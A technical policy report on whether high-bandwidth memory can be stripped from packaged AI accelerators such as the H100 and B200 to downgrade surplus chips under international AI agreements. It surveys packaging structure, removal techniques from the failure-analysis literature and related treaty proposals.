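# Removing high-bandwidth memory from packaged AI accelerators

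## How memory is attached to an AI chip, and why anyone would remove it

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The leading accelerators keep their main memory in the same package as the processor, in small stacks of a fast, expensive type called high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

If two governments agree to limit AI computing and own more accelerators than the agreement allows, they could destroy the surplus or remove the memory and keep the rest. A processor with no main memory should be a poor tool for AI. Removal is worth doing only if it makes the chip much less capable and the chip stays that way, because a country that can put the memory back in a few weeks has given up very little.

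Manufacturers do not attach high-bandwidth memory in a way meant to let anyone replace it later.

### Why the memory sits so close

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. An HBM stack is a pile of memory dies on top of a base die, with copper connections running vertically through the pile. It is fast mostly because it has so many data lines to the processor. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) reports 1,024 per stack, sixteen times as many as a DDR5 module, the memory stick in an ordinary server. Each line needs its own wire, and *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package substrate can carry wires that densely. The processor and the memory therefore sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the fine wiring between them. The wires are millimetres long, compared with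 centimetres for ordinary server or graphics memory, which keeps power consumption down.

AI work uses up this bandwidth. When a language model writes text, the processor reads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) from HBM again for each token, which is a word or part of one. It also reads a growing record of the conversation so far. In their 2025 article, Patel and colleagues conclude that memory speed, not arithmetic, limits most work of this kind. This is the basic reason to expect that removing HBM would hurt performance.

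### The package from the top down

| Layer | What it is |
|---|---|
| Lid | A metal plate that spreads heat. Some packages have a metal frame instead and leave the tops of the dies bare. |
| Logic die and HBM stacks | The processor silicon that does the arithmetic, with the memory stacks beside it. |
| Mould compound | Filled epoxy cast around the dies and stacks. |
| Microbumps | Thousands of tiny solder-capped copper joints under each die and stack. |
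| Underfill | Hardened resin that fills the gap around the microbumps and holds the parts together. |
| Interposer | The thin layer with the fine wiring between the logic die and the memory. |
| Larger solder bumps | The joints between the interposer and the substrate, fewer and much bigger than the microbumps. |
| Substrate | A laminated base that brings in power and signals from the circuit board. |

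Removing a stack is difficult partly because so many microbumps hold it in place. SK hynix, a leading HBM maker, puts 16,148 of them under an HBM4 stack, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That stack measures 12.8 by 11 millimetres, so it has about 115 microbumps per square millimetre. Older stacks, such as those on the H100, have fewer. In both old and new stacks, the microbumps face down into a gap full of hard resin, and no tool can reach them one at a time.

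The sides of an HBM stack are not much more accessible. The stack has to match the height of the logic die next to it, and the industry's standard height has risen from 720 to 775 microns, the thickness of an ordinary silicon wafer. Because the tops are level and mould compound fills the gaps, there is very little of the stack to grip.

### The H100 and the B200

The H100 has one logic die of 814 square millimetres with six memory positions around it. In the 80 GB version, five of these hold working stacks of 16 GB each. The sixth holds a dummy, a blank piece of silicon that supports the structure, so Nvidia already sells this processor with one memory position out of use. Each working stack has eight memory dies and a base die. The interposer therefore carries 47 pieces of silicon, 45 of which belong to the memory.

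TechInsights (2025), a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that the B200 contains two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, each with eight memory dies over a controller die, for a total of 74 pieces of silicon. Stripping the memory from an H100 therefore takes five separate removals (six if the dummy has to go too), and stripping it from a B200 takes eight. Each removal could damage the processor.

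The two chips also use different versions of Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), a packaging technology from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

The H100 uses CoWoS-S, in which the interposer is a single sheet of silicon. Chipmaking tools normally print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and the H100's logic die nearly fills that area. To make room for memory, TSMC prints several such areas side by side and stitches the patterns together. The largest interposer made this way in 2023, for AMD's MI300 accelerator, was about three and a half times the normal limit. The sheet is only 100 microns thick, about the same as office paper, and Patel and colleagues warned in their 2023 article that larger sheets risk cracking or peeling apart during manufacture.

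CoWoS-L avoids this problem by replacing the single silicon sheet with an interposer made mostly of copper wiring in layers of organic material. It has small silicon bridges only where neighbouring dies need the finest connections. This allows larger packages. In 2023 TSMC was developing a CoWoS-L interposer six times the printing limit, but had announced no all-silicon interposer larger than four times the limit. TechInsights identifies the B200 as the first commercial product to use CoWoS-L.

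The difference matters for memory removal at the landing site, the patch of interposer pads to which a stack was bonded. On an H100, the landing site is part of a brittle but uniform piece of silicon, which expands with heat at about the same rate as the dies above it. On a B200, it lies over a patchwork of resin, copper and silicon, which expand at different rates. Patel and colleagues believe that problems of this sort, warping and poor stability under heat, led AMD to switch the MI300 to silicon after first planning it around CoWoS-R, which has an organic interposer and no bridges. A removal method that works on an H100 may well fail on a B200, so evidence about one chip should not automatically be applied to the other.

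### Why the order of assembly matters

The name Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate gives the order of the work. For the all-silicon version it typically goes like this:

1. The factory makes many interposers side by side on one wafer and leaves them uncut.
2. It places the logic dies and the HBM stacks on the wafer and joins their microbumps to the pads.
3. It runs underfill into the gaps, casts mould compound around everything and grinds the top flat.
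4. It thins the wafer from behind until the vertical connections show, adds the larger solder bumps, and cuts the wafer into separate units.
5. It mounts each unit on a substrate, adds more underfill, and fits the lid or frame.

Removing an HBM stack means undoing part of step 2 while leaving steps 3 to 5 intact everywhere else. An ordinary server avoids this problem because its memory goes into a socket near the end of the build and comes out the same way. According to ServeTheHome, SK hynix said in its Hot Chips talk that memory used to come last in system assembly but now comes first in AI packages, so the stacks and the interposer have to withstand every later step.

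Manufacturers' practices suggest that they treat the joint as final. SK hynix tests each finished stack before packaging, because a bad one would waste the costly interposer under it. Manufacturers bond the memory permanently even though the industry has strong reasons to want it replaceable. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that HBM accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, and Patel and colleagues report in their 2025 article that HBM faults are the most common cause of GPU failure in large data centres.

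Removal may still be possible. A manufacturer that replaces a stack needs a product it can sell with a warranty, at a cost below that of a new one. A government that wants to disable surplus chips can accept a much lower standard. The memory does not have to survive, and the processor only has to work well enough to be worth keeping. The industry has had little reason to find out how cheaply and reliably a factory could meet that standard.

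### Destroying chips, watching them, or downgrading them

A major advantage of destroying chips is that inspectors can easily verify it. In the simplest deal, each side destroys an agreed share of its chips once AI reaches some level of capability. Nobody then has to work out what those chips are computing or inspect them again.

The harder part is knowing how many chips there were to begin with. If a country with 100,000 accelerators hides 5,000 and destroys 90 per cent of the 95,000 it declares, it keeps 14,500, which is 45 per cent more than the 10,000 the deal intended. A small miscount matters more when the cut is deeper, and public estimates of chip production can differ widely. Two estimates of Huawei's output for 2025, for example, differ by about 50 per cent. Memory removal has the same weakness as destruction, because it can't be done to chips that nobody has found.

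Destroying chips is also wasteful, because even an old GPU can do useful civilian work, whereas a warhead beyond what deterrence requires has almost no other use. Some people would accept that waste. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) for getting rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that build them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the opposite choice in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lets existing chips keep running in declared facilities under inspection. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement could start on dangerous AI quickly, because the hardware would already be in place. If the world had decommissioned its chips and the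 supply chain behind them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They accept the shorter warning time to keep the safe uses of today's AI.

Other designs keep the chips but let the rival shut them off. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a scheme called Plan A, under which the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running.

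Removing memory would be a middle option between monitoring chips and destroying them. The nearest nuclear parallel is probably blending weapons-grade uranium down into reactor fuel, which keeps a civilian value but can't be returned to weapons grade without an enrichment plant. Restoring a stripped chip, meaning an accelerator that has lost all its HBM stacks but still has its logic die, would similarly require a supply of HBM and an advanced packaging line. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* treats an AI chip as the product of three specialised inputs: logic wafers, which the stripped chip already contains, HBM and packaging.

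The value of removing HBM therefore depends largely on how long rebonding takes (attaching working HBM to the stripped chip again). An operator can switch a powered-down data centre back on within hours, while replacing destroyed chips requires factories and takes years. Stripping would be little better than switching off if rebonding took a month, but if it took most of the time needed to make new accelerators, stripping would protect nearly as well as destruction and leave something useful behind. Yield also matters, because a state that ruins nine in ten chips while rebonding them recovers few working accelerators.

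The first inspection would be only slightly harder than with destruction, because an inspector can see that a stack is gone. But someone could later reattach memory to a stripped chip, so inspectors would have to keep the chip in custody or return to check on it. The parties would also have to decide what to do with the removed stacks. Working stacks are valuable, and a cheater would need them to restore stripped chips. For such an agreement, a removal process that ruins the stacks may be better than one that preserves them.

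### What the treaty proposals contain

The best survey of the alternatives comes from the Existential Risk Observatory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorted their measures by purpose. One group consists of hardware-level controls, which cap what a chip can do, and it has three entries:

- Five of the eight proposals include limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay in moving data).
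- Four include kill-switches.
- Two include limits on the rate of arithmetic or on its numerical precision.

Memory removal is not among them. This is weaker evidence than it looks that nobody has proposed it, because Koopmanschap and Barten excluded works that introduce only a single policy and merged similar measures into broad categories. Their rules would have excluded a short paper devoted to removing HBM. Still, the idea doesn't seem to appear in any published proposal outside the eight either. For now it has to be judged on its technical merits, since there is no detailed treaty text or body of criticism to draw on.

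The term "bandwidth" can also be misleading in this literature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, analyzes in detail limits on the bandwidth between chips, which are meant to stop many accelerators from working together on one large training run while leaving each free to run finished models. Removing HBM would instead cut the traffic between a single processor and its own memory.

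The closest existing provision, in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would let the treaty's technical body restrict the memory bandwidth at which chips operate, as one way to tell permitted use from prohibited training. The chip's memory would stay in place, and whoever controls the restriction could presumably lift it. Removing the memory stacks would be a much cruder way to achieve the same end, but a software update could not undo it.

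Why nobody has gone further is unknown, but the reason may partly be how these proposals measure chips. Scher and colleagues rate an accelerator by its arithmetic speed, with one H100 as the unit. They argue that operations per second matter more for training than HBM and other features do, although their limit on unmonitored clusters also counts memory. By arithmetic speed, an H100 stripped of its HBM still counts as a full H100, because its arithmetic units are intact. A treaty that gave credit for removing HBM would need a measure that reflects what a chip can do with the memory it has.

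The amount of work may also be part of the reason, since shredding chips is much simpler than removing their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If an agreement made a tenth of them surplus, and each carried five to eight stacks, like the H100 and B200, there would be between 10 and 16 million stacks to remove.

The draft's clause on surplus hardware would leave little room for removing memory in any case. Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips still count as functional until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell their components without its express permission. If a government stripped the memory from 10,000 H100s under those terms, the chips would still count as functional until they were certified destroyed, and the government would need permission to reuse the memory.

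## Taking a memory stack off without breaking the processor

How hard it is to remove an HBM stack depends on what has to survive. It is easiest to keep only the logic die working. It is harder to keep the landing site usable too, so that someone could bond new memory there later, and hardest to save the removed stack as well.

A downgrade needs only the easiest kind of removal, in which the operator can grind the stack to dust. Damage to the landing site even helps, because it makes new memory harder to fit. Most of the engineering literature deals with more demanding jobs. Packaging engineers do rework, which means taking off a faulty die and putting a good one in its place. Failure analysts open broken chips to find out what went wrong, and they try to disturb as little as possible. When an engineer writes that removal is impractical, they often mean removal and replacement together. A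 failure analysis technique that opens a package neatly for a microscope also may not leave a chip that runs, so its success doesn't show that it would work for a downgrade.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which they removed HBM from an interposer and then showed that the processor beside it still worked. Apart from a few reports of people desoldering HBM, the evidence covers only parts of the process, often on quite different packages.

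The whole job goes roughly like this:

1. Take off the lid, if there is one.
2. Clear the mould compound from around the stack.
3. Break the grip of the underfill.
4. Melt or cut the microbumps.
5. Lift the stack away.
6. Clean the exposed site and seal it.

### The lid and the mould compound

A technician can easily remove the lid by cutting through its adhesive, but the lid also helps keep the package flat. *Module stress reduction for 2.5D TSV based heterogeneous package* describes simulations and physical tests of a 72-millimetre package with a silicon interposer. The choice of underfill and lid adhesive proved critical to both warping and resistance to mechanical stress. Removing the lid and the memory upsets the balance of stresses that the manufacturer set for the complete package.

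The mould compound takes longer to remove. Acid dissolves it quickly but often also corrodes the microbumps, bond pads and board, according to Biswas, Varshney and colleagues in *Physical Security Assessment of Advanced Packaging Structures*. They used microwave-induced plasma instead. Microwaves split oxygen gas into highly reactive single atoms, and a nozzle directs these at a small area. The oxygen removes the resin but leaves behind the mineral filler mixed into it, so the machine washes the filler off in an ultrasonic bath and repeats the process. The atoms carry no electric charge, so they do not damage the silicon the way charged particles in other plasmas can.

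Hunt, Bader and colleagues at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries had already tried two plasmas on a package with a silicon interposer, one large test die and four smaller dies around it (*Methods to Enable Fault Isolation on 2.5D Molded Interposer Packages*, 2021). The first, which contained a fluorine compound, cleared the mould in a few hours but also attacked the interposer's protective coating and damaged the wiring. On the next attempt, they thinned the mould to 200 microns with a laser and finished with the oxygen plasma. Twelve rounds of etching and washing took about 11 hours, cleared the mould along one edge and left the coating intact. They then connected wires to the contacts under the package and traced a manufacturing fault to a single link in the interposer's wiring. This result is useful electrical evidence about the interposer, but the dies on top were test pieces, not a working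 processor.

Eleven hours an edge is acceptable for one faulty package but far too slow for millions. A machine running all year at that pace would clear about 800 edges, or 400 H100s, since an H100 has memory along two sides. A factory that only wanted to downgrade chips would probably use a mill or a saw for most of the work. *Selective Die Exposure in Multi-Chip Modules Using Mechanical Milling Technique* (2026) reports that controlled milling can remove mould from packages with several dies without changing their electrical behaviour.

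Biswas and colleagues came closest to the real target when they used plasma on an Nvidia Tesla P100, an older accelerator with HBM2 in a CoWoS package. The plasma cleared the mould around the memory down to the interposer, including in the narrow gap between the memory and the GPU. This uncovered the sides of the HBM stack, but they did not try to lift it. They report no damage, based on images. They argue that the process should leave circuits working, and other users of this kind of plasma have treated a memory card and still read its data afterwards. However, Biswas and colleagues list keeping a commercial chip electrically active through the process as future work.

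### Why the underfill is the hard part

After the mould is removed, the stack is still attached by thousands of joints set in a hard resin called underfill. In *Electrically Testing Non-underfilled Flip Chip Assemblies*, a 2017 study from the Université de Sherbrooke and IBM, Cloutier, Danovitch and Foisy write that underfill makes it "extremely difficult" to remove a die. They describe removing and replacing underfilled dies as "arduous if not impossible".

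Dies were easier to remove from older multi-die packages, which used ceramic substrates, lead solder and no underfill, and engineers have a well-documented method for doing it. Ceramic expands with heat by about 6.2 parts per million per degree Celsius, fairly close to silicon's 2.5. The industry then moved to cheaper organic substrates, which expand by 17 to 20 parts per million. The solder joints had to absorb much more movement, and lead-free solder, which is stiffer, passed more of the stress on to the chip. Underfill resin protects the joints by spreading that stress over the whole area of the die, but it also makes the die harder to remove.

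Plasma helps little here. When Biswas and colleagues considered etching sideways under the dies of the P100, they found the gap too narrow for enough gas to get in. The middle of an HBM4 stack is 5.5 millimetres from its nearest edge, and the gap beneath is a few tens of microns high, so the gas would have to travel more than a hundred times the height of the gap. *Benefits of using a CF4-Free Microwave Induced Plasma (MIP) Spot Etch Process* (Distelhurst, Bader and colleagues, 2020) does report removing underfill and reaching microbumps in packages of this general type. According to its abstract, however, the microbumps were examined in cross-section, which requires cutting through the package first. That is acceptable in failure analysis but not when the processor has to be kept.

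The remaining method is to use heat and force. Cured underfill softens when heated but does not melt, so an operator has to twist or pry the stack loose while the solder is liquid. If the resin sticks to the interposer pads more strongly than the pads stick to the silicon, the pads come off with the stack.

Torn pads would ruin a rework, but they are acceptable in a downgrade if the damage stays where the stack was attached. On an H100 it may spread, because the same 100-micron sheet of silicon lies under the memory and the logic die. A crack that starts under a stack could run beneath the processor and cut its power or signal connections. A B200 has no continuous sheet of silicon for a crack to follow, but a hard pull could peel apart its layers of resin and copper.

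### Melting the joints with a laser or a built-in heater

Heating the whole package in an oven is the simplest way to melt the solder, but it also melts the joints under the logic die and the other stacks. Two patents describe ways to heat only the part being removed.

*Semiconductor package and rework process for the same* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes a method owned by TSMC for replacing a faulty component. An infrared laser shines on the back of the component until the solder underneath melts. A vacuum tool lifts the component off, the operator clears the leftover solder, and a replacement goes into the same place. The laser heats an area between 100 and 120 per cent of the component's size, because the nearest solder balls may be less than 150 microns away. The neighbouring joints still get warm. Solder reacts with the metal pad it touches to form a layer of intermetallic compound,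 which is more brittle than solder. In the joints closest to the laser, this layer can end up at least twice as thick as elsewhere.

The component in their example is a passive device, such as a capacitor, about 2 millimetres square and 40 microns thick, with two terminals. An HBM4 stack covers 35 times the area, is almost twenty times as thick, and has 16,148 microbumps.

A larger stack also makes the heating area harder to confine. At the 120 per cent limit, the beam would spill about 0.1 millimetres past each edge of the small device, which fits inside the 0.15-millimetre gap. With an HBM4 stack it would spill nearly 0.6 millimetres, probably onto the logic die or the next stack. An operator could narrow the beam, but the outer microbumps might then stay solid while those in the middle melted. The heat also has to pass down through all the memory dies, which have small solder joints of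 their own, so the stack could start to separate before its bottom joints melt.

The timing may matter even more than the size. The TSMC process removes the component during manufacture, before any underfill goes under it, so the laser only has to melt solder. On a finished accelerator, the laser would melt the solder, but the underfill resin would still hold the stack in place.

Suppliers sell equipment for this sort of work. *Laser Assisted Bonding* (2020), an advertisement in Chip Scale Review, offers selective removal of bad dies and replacement on the spot, but it gives no results for HBM.

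The other patent, IBM's *Implementing selective rework for chip stacks and silicon carrier assemblies* (Bartley, Becker and colleagues, 2013), proposes building a heater into the chip. Before assembly, the factory adds a thin grid of metal, such as tungsten or nichrome, to the back of each chip. To remove a chip later, the operator warms the whole assembly to just below the solder's melting point and pushes wedge-shaped tools in from two sides. The tools press against contacts at the edges of the grid and pass a current through it. This heats the grid, which melts the nearby solder while the joints in the other layers stay solid, and the wedges then force the chips apart.

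This is a neat way to control which joints melt. The example has joints 20 microns across and 50 microns apart on a chip 10 millimetres square, which is far closer to HBM's dimensions than the TSMC patent. But the design comes with no test results and makes no provision for underfill. It also cannot help with existing accelerators, which were made without the metal grid. Even on a chip with the grid, mould compound would block the wedges until someone cleared it.

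Neither method is much good at saving the removed stack. Yu and colleagues accept that the laser may ruin the component, which was faulty anyway. Heat also ages HBM. In a student project at Purdue University, the microbumps in HBM chips reached the industry's failure limit for electrical resistance after five weeks at 125°C. Removal heats the stack above the melting point of solder for only a few minutes, but the reaction between solder and copper that causes this ageing speeds up as the temperature rises. A stack that came off intact would have lost some of its working life, and a buyer would have to test it before using it.

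### How heat distorts the package

The expansion figures from Cloutier and colleagues can be used to estimate how much more some parts of a package expand than others when the whole package is heated. A heated part lengthens by its original length times its expansion rate times the rise in temperature.

Suppose a 50-millimetre-wide package heats up by 192 degrees, from room temperature (25°C) to 217°C, where common lead-free solder starts to melt.

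- Silicon grows by 50 mm × 2.5 millionths × 192, or about 0.024 mm.
- An organic substrate grows by 50 mm × 17 to 20 millionths × 192, or about 0.163 to 0.192 mm.

The substrate therefore grows by 0.139 to 0.168 millimetres more than the silicon. Both expand from the middle, so the mismatch at each edge is half that, or 70 to 84 microns. In Cloutier and colleagues' test packages, the solder joints between die and substrate were 100 microns wide and about 60 microns tall. If the substrate were free to expand, it would shift by most of a joint's width relative to the silicon at each edge.

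Solder and resin keep a real substrate from sliding, so the package bends like a heated strip made of two metals. The silicon is also narrower than the package. With an interposer 39 millimetres wide, the mismatch at each edge would be about 54 to 66 microns.

The estimate also wrongly assumes that the package is free of stress at room temperature. The factory joined the parts while they were hot, so a cold package is already under stress, and gentle heating relieves some of it. The danger is probably greater later, when the parts cool and set in slightly different positions after the resin has softened and some of the solder has melted.

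Most of this mismatch is between a silicon interposer and the substrate, so the microbumps under an HBM stack are under less stress. But the interposer is very thin and bends with whatever is beneath it. The logic die can also fail internally. Cloutier and colleagues point out that lead-free solder passes more stress to the fragile insulating layers in the chip's wiring. If those layers crack, the processor may not work even though every joint beneath it looks perfect.

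This is a good reason to heat a small area. If only the ground under one HBM4 stack reaches 217°C, the mismatch at the edges of the hot patch falls to about 18 to 22 microns. But silicon conducts heat well, so the interposer carries it towards the logic die and the other stacks. Warming the whole package first, as in the IBM patent, makes the temperature more even but leaves every other joint only a few degrees from melting. Solder that melts inside hard resin has no room to expand, so it can push into small gaps and connect joints that should be separate.

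An operator also has to repeat all this for every stack. Joints near two stacks may heat up more than once, and their brittle layers will thicken each time.

### Grinding the stack away

If the memory does not have to survive, the operator can avoid most of these problems by removing it without heat. Circuit-board repairers already do this with components held down by underfill, and call it "cold removal". According to a May 2026 column in SMT007 Magazine, they mill the component down until about 100 to 150 microns remain above the board, along with a thin layer of underfill. They can then clean off the remaining resin and solder and fit a new component.

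The best evidence that a processor can survive the removal of its memory comes from phones. *Innovative FA hardware solution to enable system-level debug of 3D ICs* (Endrinal, Saujauddin and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google and Delft University of Technology on mobile processors. In these packages, a DRAM chip, the phone's main memory, is stacked on top of the logic die. Failure analysts routinely grind off the DRAM and run electrical tests on the processor without it.

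Endrinal and colleagues also wanted to run the full phone software, which required memory. They ground away the DRAM and the wiring beneath it, then polished the logic die until only about 50 microns of silicon remained. This exposed copper contacts around the die. They plated the contacts and connected a new DRAM chip through a card with needle-like probes. The processor ran standard Android stress tests, with memory speeds of up to 6.3 gigabits per second on each data line.

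The phone experiment shows that a logic die can keep working after someone grinds off its memory and much of its own silicon. But the phone package differs considerably from an H100. Its contacts were about 210 microns apart, while the microbumps under an HBM4 stack are about 93 microns apart on average, or five times as dense. The phone package also has no thin interposer under both the processor and the memory.

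Grinding might be easier on an accelerator in one respect, because the operator does not have to grind all the way down. An older HBM stack is about 720 microns tall and contains nine dies, which average 80 microns each. If the mill stops 100 to 150 microns above the interposer, the same margin used in circuit-board work, it destroys nearly all the memory but leaves the base die and perhaps part of the lowest memory die. The microbumps and underfill stay in place, and nothing pulls on the interposer. The remaining silicon also covers the site where a new stack would attach, so a state that wanted to fit new memory would first have to deal with all the difficulties of underfill.

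An inspector would have to confirm that the remnant could not store anything useful, but this should be easy to check from its thickness. Removing the whole stack, down to the bare pads, is worse for a downgrade than leaving a remnant, because it puts the processor at more risk and makes the site easier to reuse.

Milling is also risky because the tool has to work close to the logic die without touching it, and vibration could crack the thin silicon. The remaining parts may also shift as the stack is removed, because it helped hold the package in its original shape. Kor, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Decapsulation of 3D multi-die stacked package*, report that packages warp and dies crack when analysts dig through a stack of dies, even with a combination of laser, mechanical and chemical methods. Equipment makers are also studying how removal affects neighbouring parts. Richardson and Fox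 (2025), in *Sample Preparation and Device De-processing*, removed small dies mechanically to examine the stresses they create in a package.

Nobody has published a yield for milling HBM off an accelerator. A government could measure it fairly cheaply by trying the process on a few hundred old chips. The government can accept quite a high failure rate, since the alternative is to shred all the chips.

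### Cleaning the site and switching the chip on

If the operator melts the microbumps and lifts the stack, some of the solder comes off with it and some stays on the pads. Yu and colleagues warn that too much leftover solder can form bridges between pads even before a new part goes on. They suggest removing it with a vacuum nozzle or a piece of metal that solder sticks to. A related patent from TSMC also includes solder removal as a separate step. Those patents aim to prepare a surface for new memory, which is a much stricter standard than a downgrade requires, because here the site only has to be free of short circuits.

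A short circuit could disable the package even if the stack comes off without damaging the logic die. An HBM stack gets its power through the interposer, and removing the stack exposes supply pads about a tenth of a millimetre from pads connected to ground. A thread of solder could join them. If the stack is only partly milled away, copper smeared across the cut connections inside it could also cause a short. The board may then fail to power the package at all, or burn out part of it.

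Open connections are a milder problem. The logic die still has circuits that expect signals from memory, and an input with nothing attached can drift between on and off, which wastes power and may produce false signals. The H100 works with a dummy in one of its six memory positions, which is some reassurance, but Nvidia presumably configures the chip at the factory to ignore that position, and it does not sell an H100 with all six empty. An operator may have to cut the memory's power supply on the circuit board or change the chip's settings before the chip will start.

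The exposed metal also needs protection. Endrinal and colleagues found that bare copper contacts oxidise quickly, so they coated theirs with nickel, palladium and gold because they wanted to reuse them. For a downgrade, where the contacts won't be reused, covering the whole site with insulating resin would be simpler and would also keep out moisture and dust.

The empty space can also cause mechanical trouble. A heat sink normally presses down on the logic die and the stacks together. With the stacks gone, it rests on the logic die alone and can tip to one side. Cloutier and colleagues measured how a tilted load deforms solder joints without underfill. Under a level load, joints about 65 microns tall shrank to 55. When they tilted the load by about 3.5 degrees, joints on one side of a small die collapsed to 26 microns while joints on the other side stretched to 76. Underfill would prevent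 most of that movement, and an operator could also glue dummies like the H100's into the empty positions.

### What has changed since 2015

In 2015 another IBM team, Liu, Wright and colleagues, wrote in *Planarity-tolerant fine-pitch reworkable interconnections with sharp protrusions and microbumps* that closely spaced joints between stacked chips "lack rework solutions". Bartley and colleagues had said much the same about chip stacks in their 2010 patent application.

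Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the chips before joining them permanently. They made one piece of silicon with sharp metal tips and another with solder microbumps under a coat of underfill. Pressing the two together at room temperature pushed the tips into the solder and made an electrical connection. They could then test the chips and either pull them apart if they failed or melt the solder to make the joint permanent. Their test pieces had about 45,400 pairs of contacts, 50 microns apart, and more than 99.9 per cent of the ones they could measure worked. Resistance was 115 milliohms with the contacts pressed together and 34 milliohms after the solder was melted.

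Cloutier and colleagues took a similar approach two years later, with larger joints. They wanted to test dies before the underfill went in, so they checked whether unprotected joints could bear the pressure of the test equipment, and found that they could if the load was level. Both approaches make it less likely that a factory will need to remove a finished die, but they don't make removal easier.

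The table compares the methods by what their developers worked on and what they showed electrically.

| Method | Worked on | What came off | Electrical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser heating (Yu and colleagues) | Small passive devices, as a patent example | The device, before underfill | No test results |
| Built-in heater (Bartley and colleagues) | Chip stacks, as a patent design | One or more chips | No test results |
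| Oxygen plasma (Hunt and colleagues) | Test dies on a silicon interposer | Mould along one edge | Interposer wiring could still carry a test signal |
| Oxygen plasma (Biswas and colleagues) | Nvidia P100 with HBM2 | Mould around the memory | Images only |
| Grinding (Endrinal and colleagues) | Phone processor with DRAM on top | The DRAM | Processor ran stress tests with new DRAM |
| Temporary contacts (Liu and colleagues) | Two silicon test pieces | One piece, before the solder melted | Over 99.9 per cent of measured contacts worked |

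None of them removed an HBM stack from an interposer. In the two closest experiments, Biswas and colleagues had the right package but neither removed the memory nor tested the chip, while Endrinal and colleagues did both on a package that is much easier to work with.

The main progress since 2015 has been in removing mould compound without damaging what is underneath, and in showing that a processor can survive the removal of the memory above it. The underfill beneath a large die is still about as hard to remove as it was then. *A Summary of the ISTFA 2025 Panel Discussion* (Qin and Johnson, 2026) reports from a meeting of failure analysts that new package designs are arriving faster than the methods for examining them. Newer accelerators may therefore be harder to take apart cleanly.

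For a downgrade, grinding the stack most of the way down looks like the best option. It needs no heat, it doesn't disturb the underfill, and the most similar known method has worked on a real processor. The chance that at least some H100s would survive it seems high, but no one can say whether nine in ten would survive or only half until someone tries. Saving the landing site is much less certain, and saving the stack as well would probably require a process that no one has published.

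### Hybrid bonding and the seven-day window

Some newer chips use hybrid bonding instead of solder. The factory polishes two surfaces until they are extremely flat, cleans them, treats them with plasma and presses them together at room temperature. The insulating material on the two surfaces sticks together immediately. Heating then strengthens that bond and fuses the facing copper contacts. The contacts can be less than 1 micron apart, compared with 20 to 35 microns for the finest ordinary microbumps, according to Adeia's *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration*.

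Adeia, which develops and licenses this kind of bonding, has found a way to separate the dies soon after they are bonded. The bond is fairly weak just after the surfaces meet and grows stronger with time and temperature. At room temperature, an operator can remove a die for up to seven days without damaging it or the surface below. Storage at −20°C slows the chemistry and extends that period to a month or more.

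Adeia has two ways to remove a bonded die. A thin blade can start a separation at the edge, and then the tool lifts and slightly rotates the die while a vacuum catcher takes hold of it. Or the operator can glue a metal stud to the back of the die and pull straight up. In both cases the gap opens at one side and travels across the bond, so the tool doesn't have to break the whole area at once. Adeia reports that 95 to 100 per cent of electrical connections worked after a replacement die was bonded, about the same as after the original bonding.

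This is an excellent result for rework, since the die, the site and the replacement can all survive. But it is possible only until the factory heats the parts to finish the bond. Adeia says nobody can separate them without damage after that, and any accelerator in a data centre has already been through this heating.

HBM has not reached this stage. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* explains that memory makers have put off hybrid bonding, partly because it needs expensive new equipment. It will probably be used first between the memory dies inside the stack, where removing the microbumps saves height. The stack could still be attached to the interposer with solder and underfill, in which case removing it would be no harder than it is now. Removal would be much harder if a manufacturer fused the memory directly onto the logic die, because grinding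 would be the only practical method and the tool would have to stop just short of the processor.

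## What has been removed or replaced in practice

Outside the research literature, people have reportedly been removing HBM from finished packages for money, and they did not all want to keep the same part. The evidence ranges from a laboratory's own analysis to a repair firm's advertisement.

| Case | What they wanted to keep | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teardown of an Nvidia B300 | Neither part in working order | Published by the laboratory that did it |
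| Smuggling through Taiwan, 2025 | The memory | Analysts' account, based partly on sales figures; one of the companies denies it |
| Smuggling through Hong Kong, 2026 | The memory | Smugglers and customers who spoke to one news outlet |
| Replacing single stacks on the H100 and H200 | The processor | A repair firm's advertisement |

A downgrade has to keep the processor, and only the advertisement describes anyone doing that.

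### Taking a stack out to study it

TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes an HBM stack that analysts extracted from one of Nvidia's newer accelerators. Micron made the stack, which holds 36 GB in twelve memory dies on top of a base die. The analysts X-rayed it, cut a cross-section, and stripped it down layer by layer.

This is the strongest evidence that a stack can be removed from a CoWoS-L package, the type the B200 also uses. But the stack only had to keep its structure, and the processor did not have to survive. The analysis also covers the boundary between the stack and the interposer, so the analysts may have cut the stack out with a piece of interposer still attached. That would be much easier than separating the stack from the interposer at the microbumps.

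### The export rule and its gap

A US export rule led to the smuggling. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of HBM to China in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), on the grounds that advanced AI models need the memory's capacity and speed. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM.

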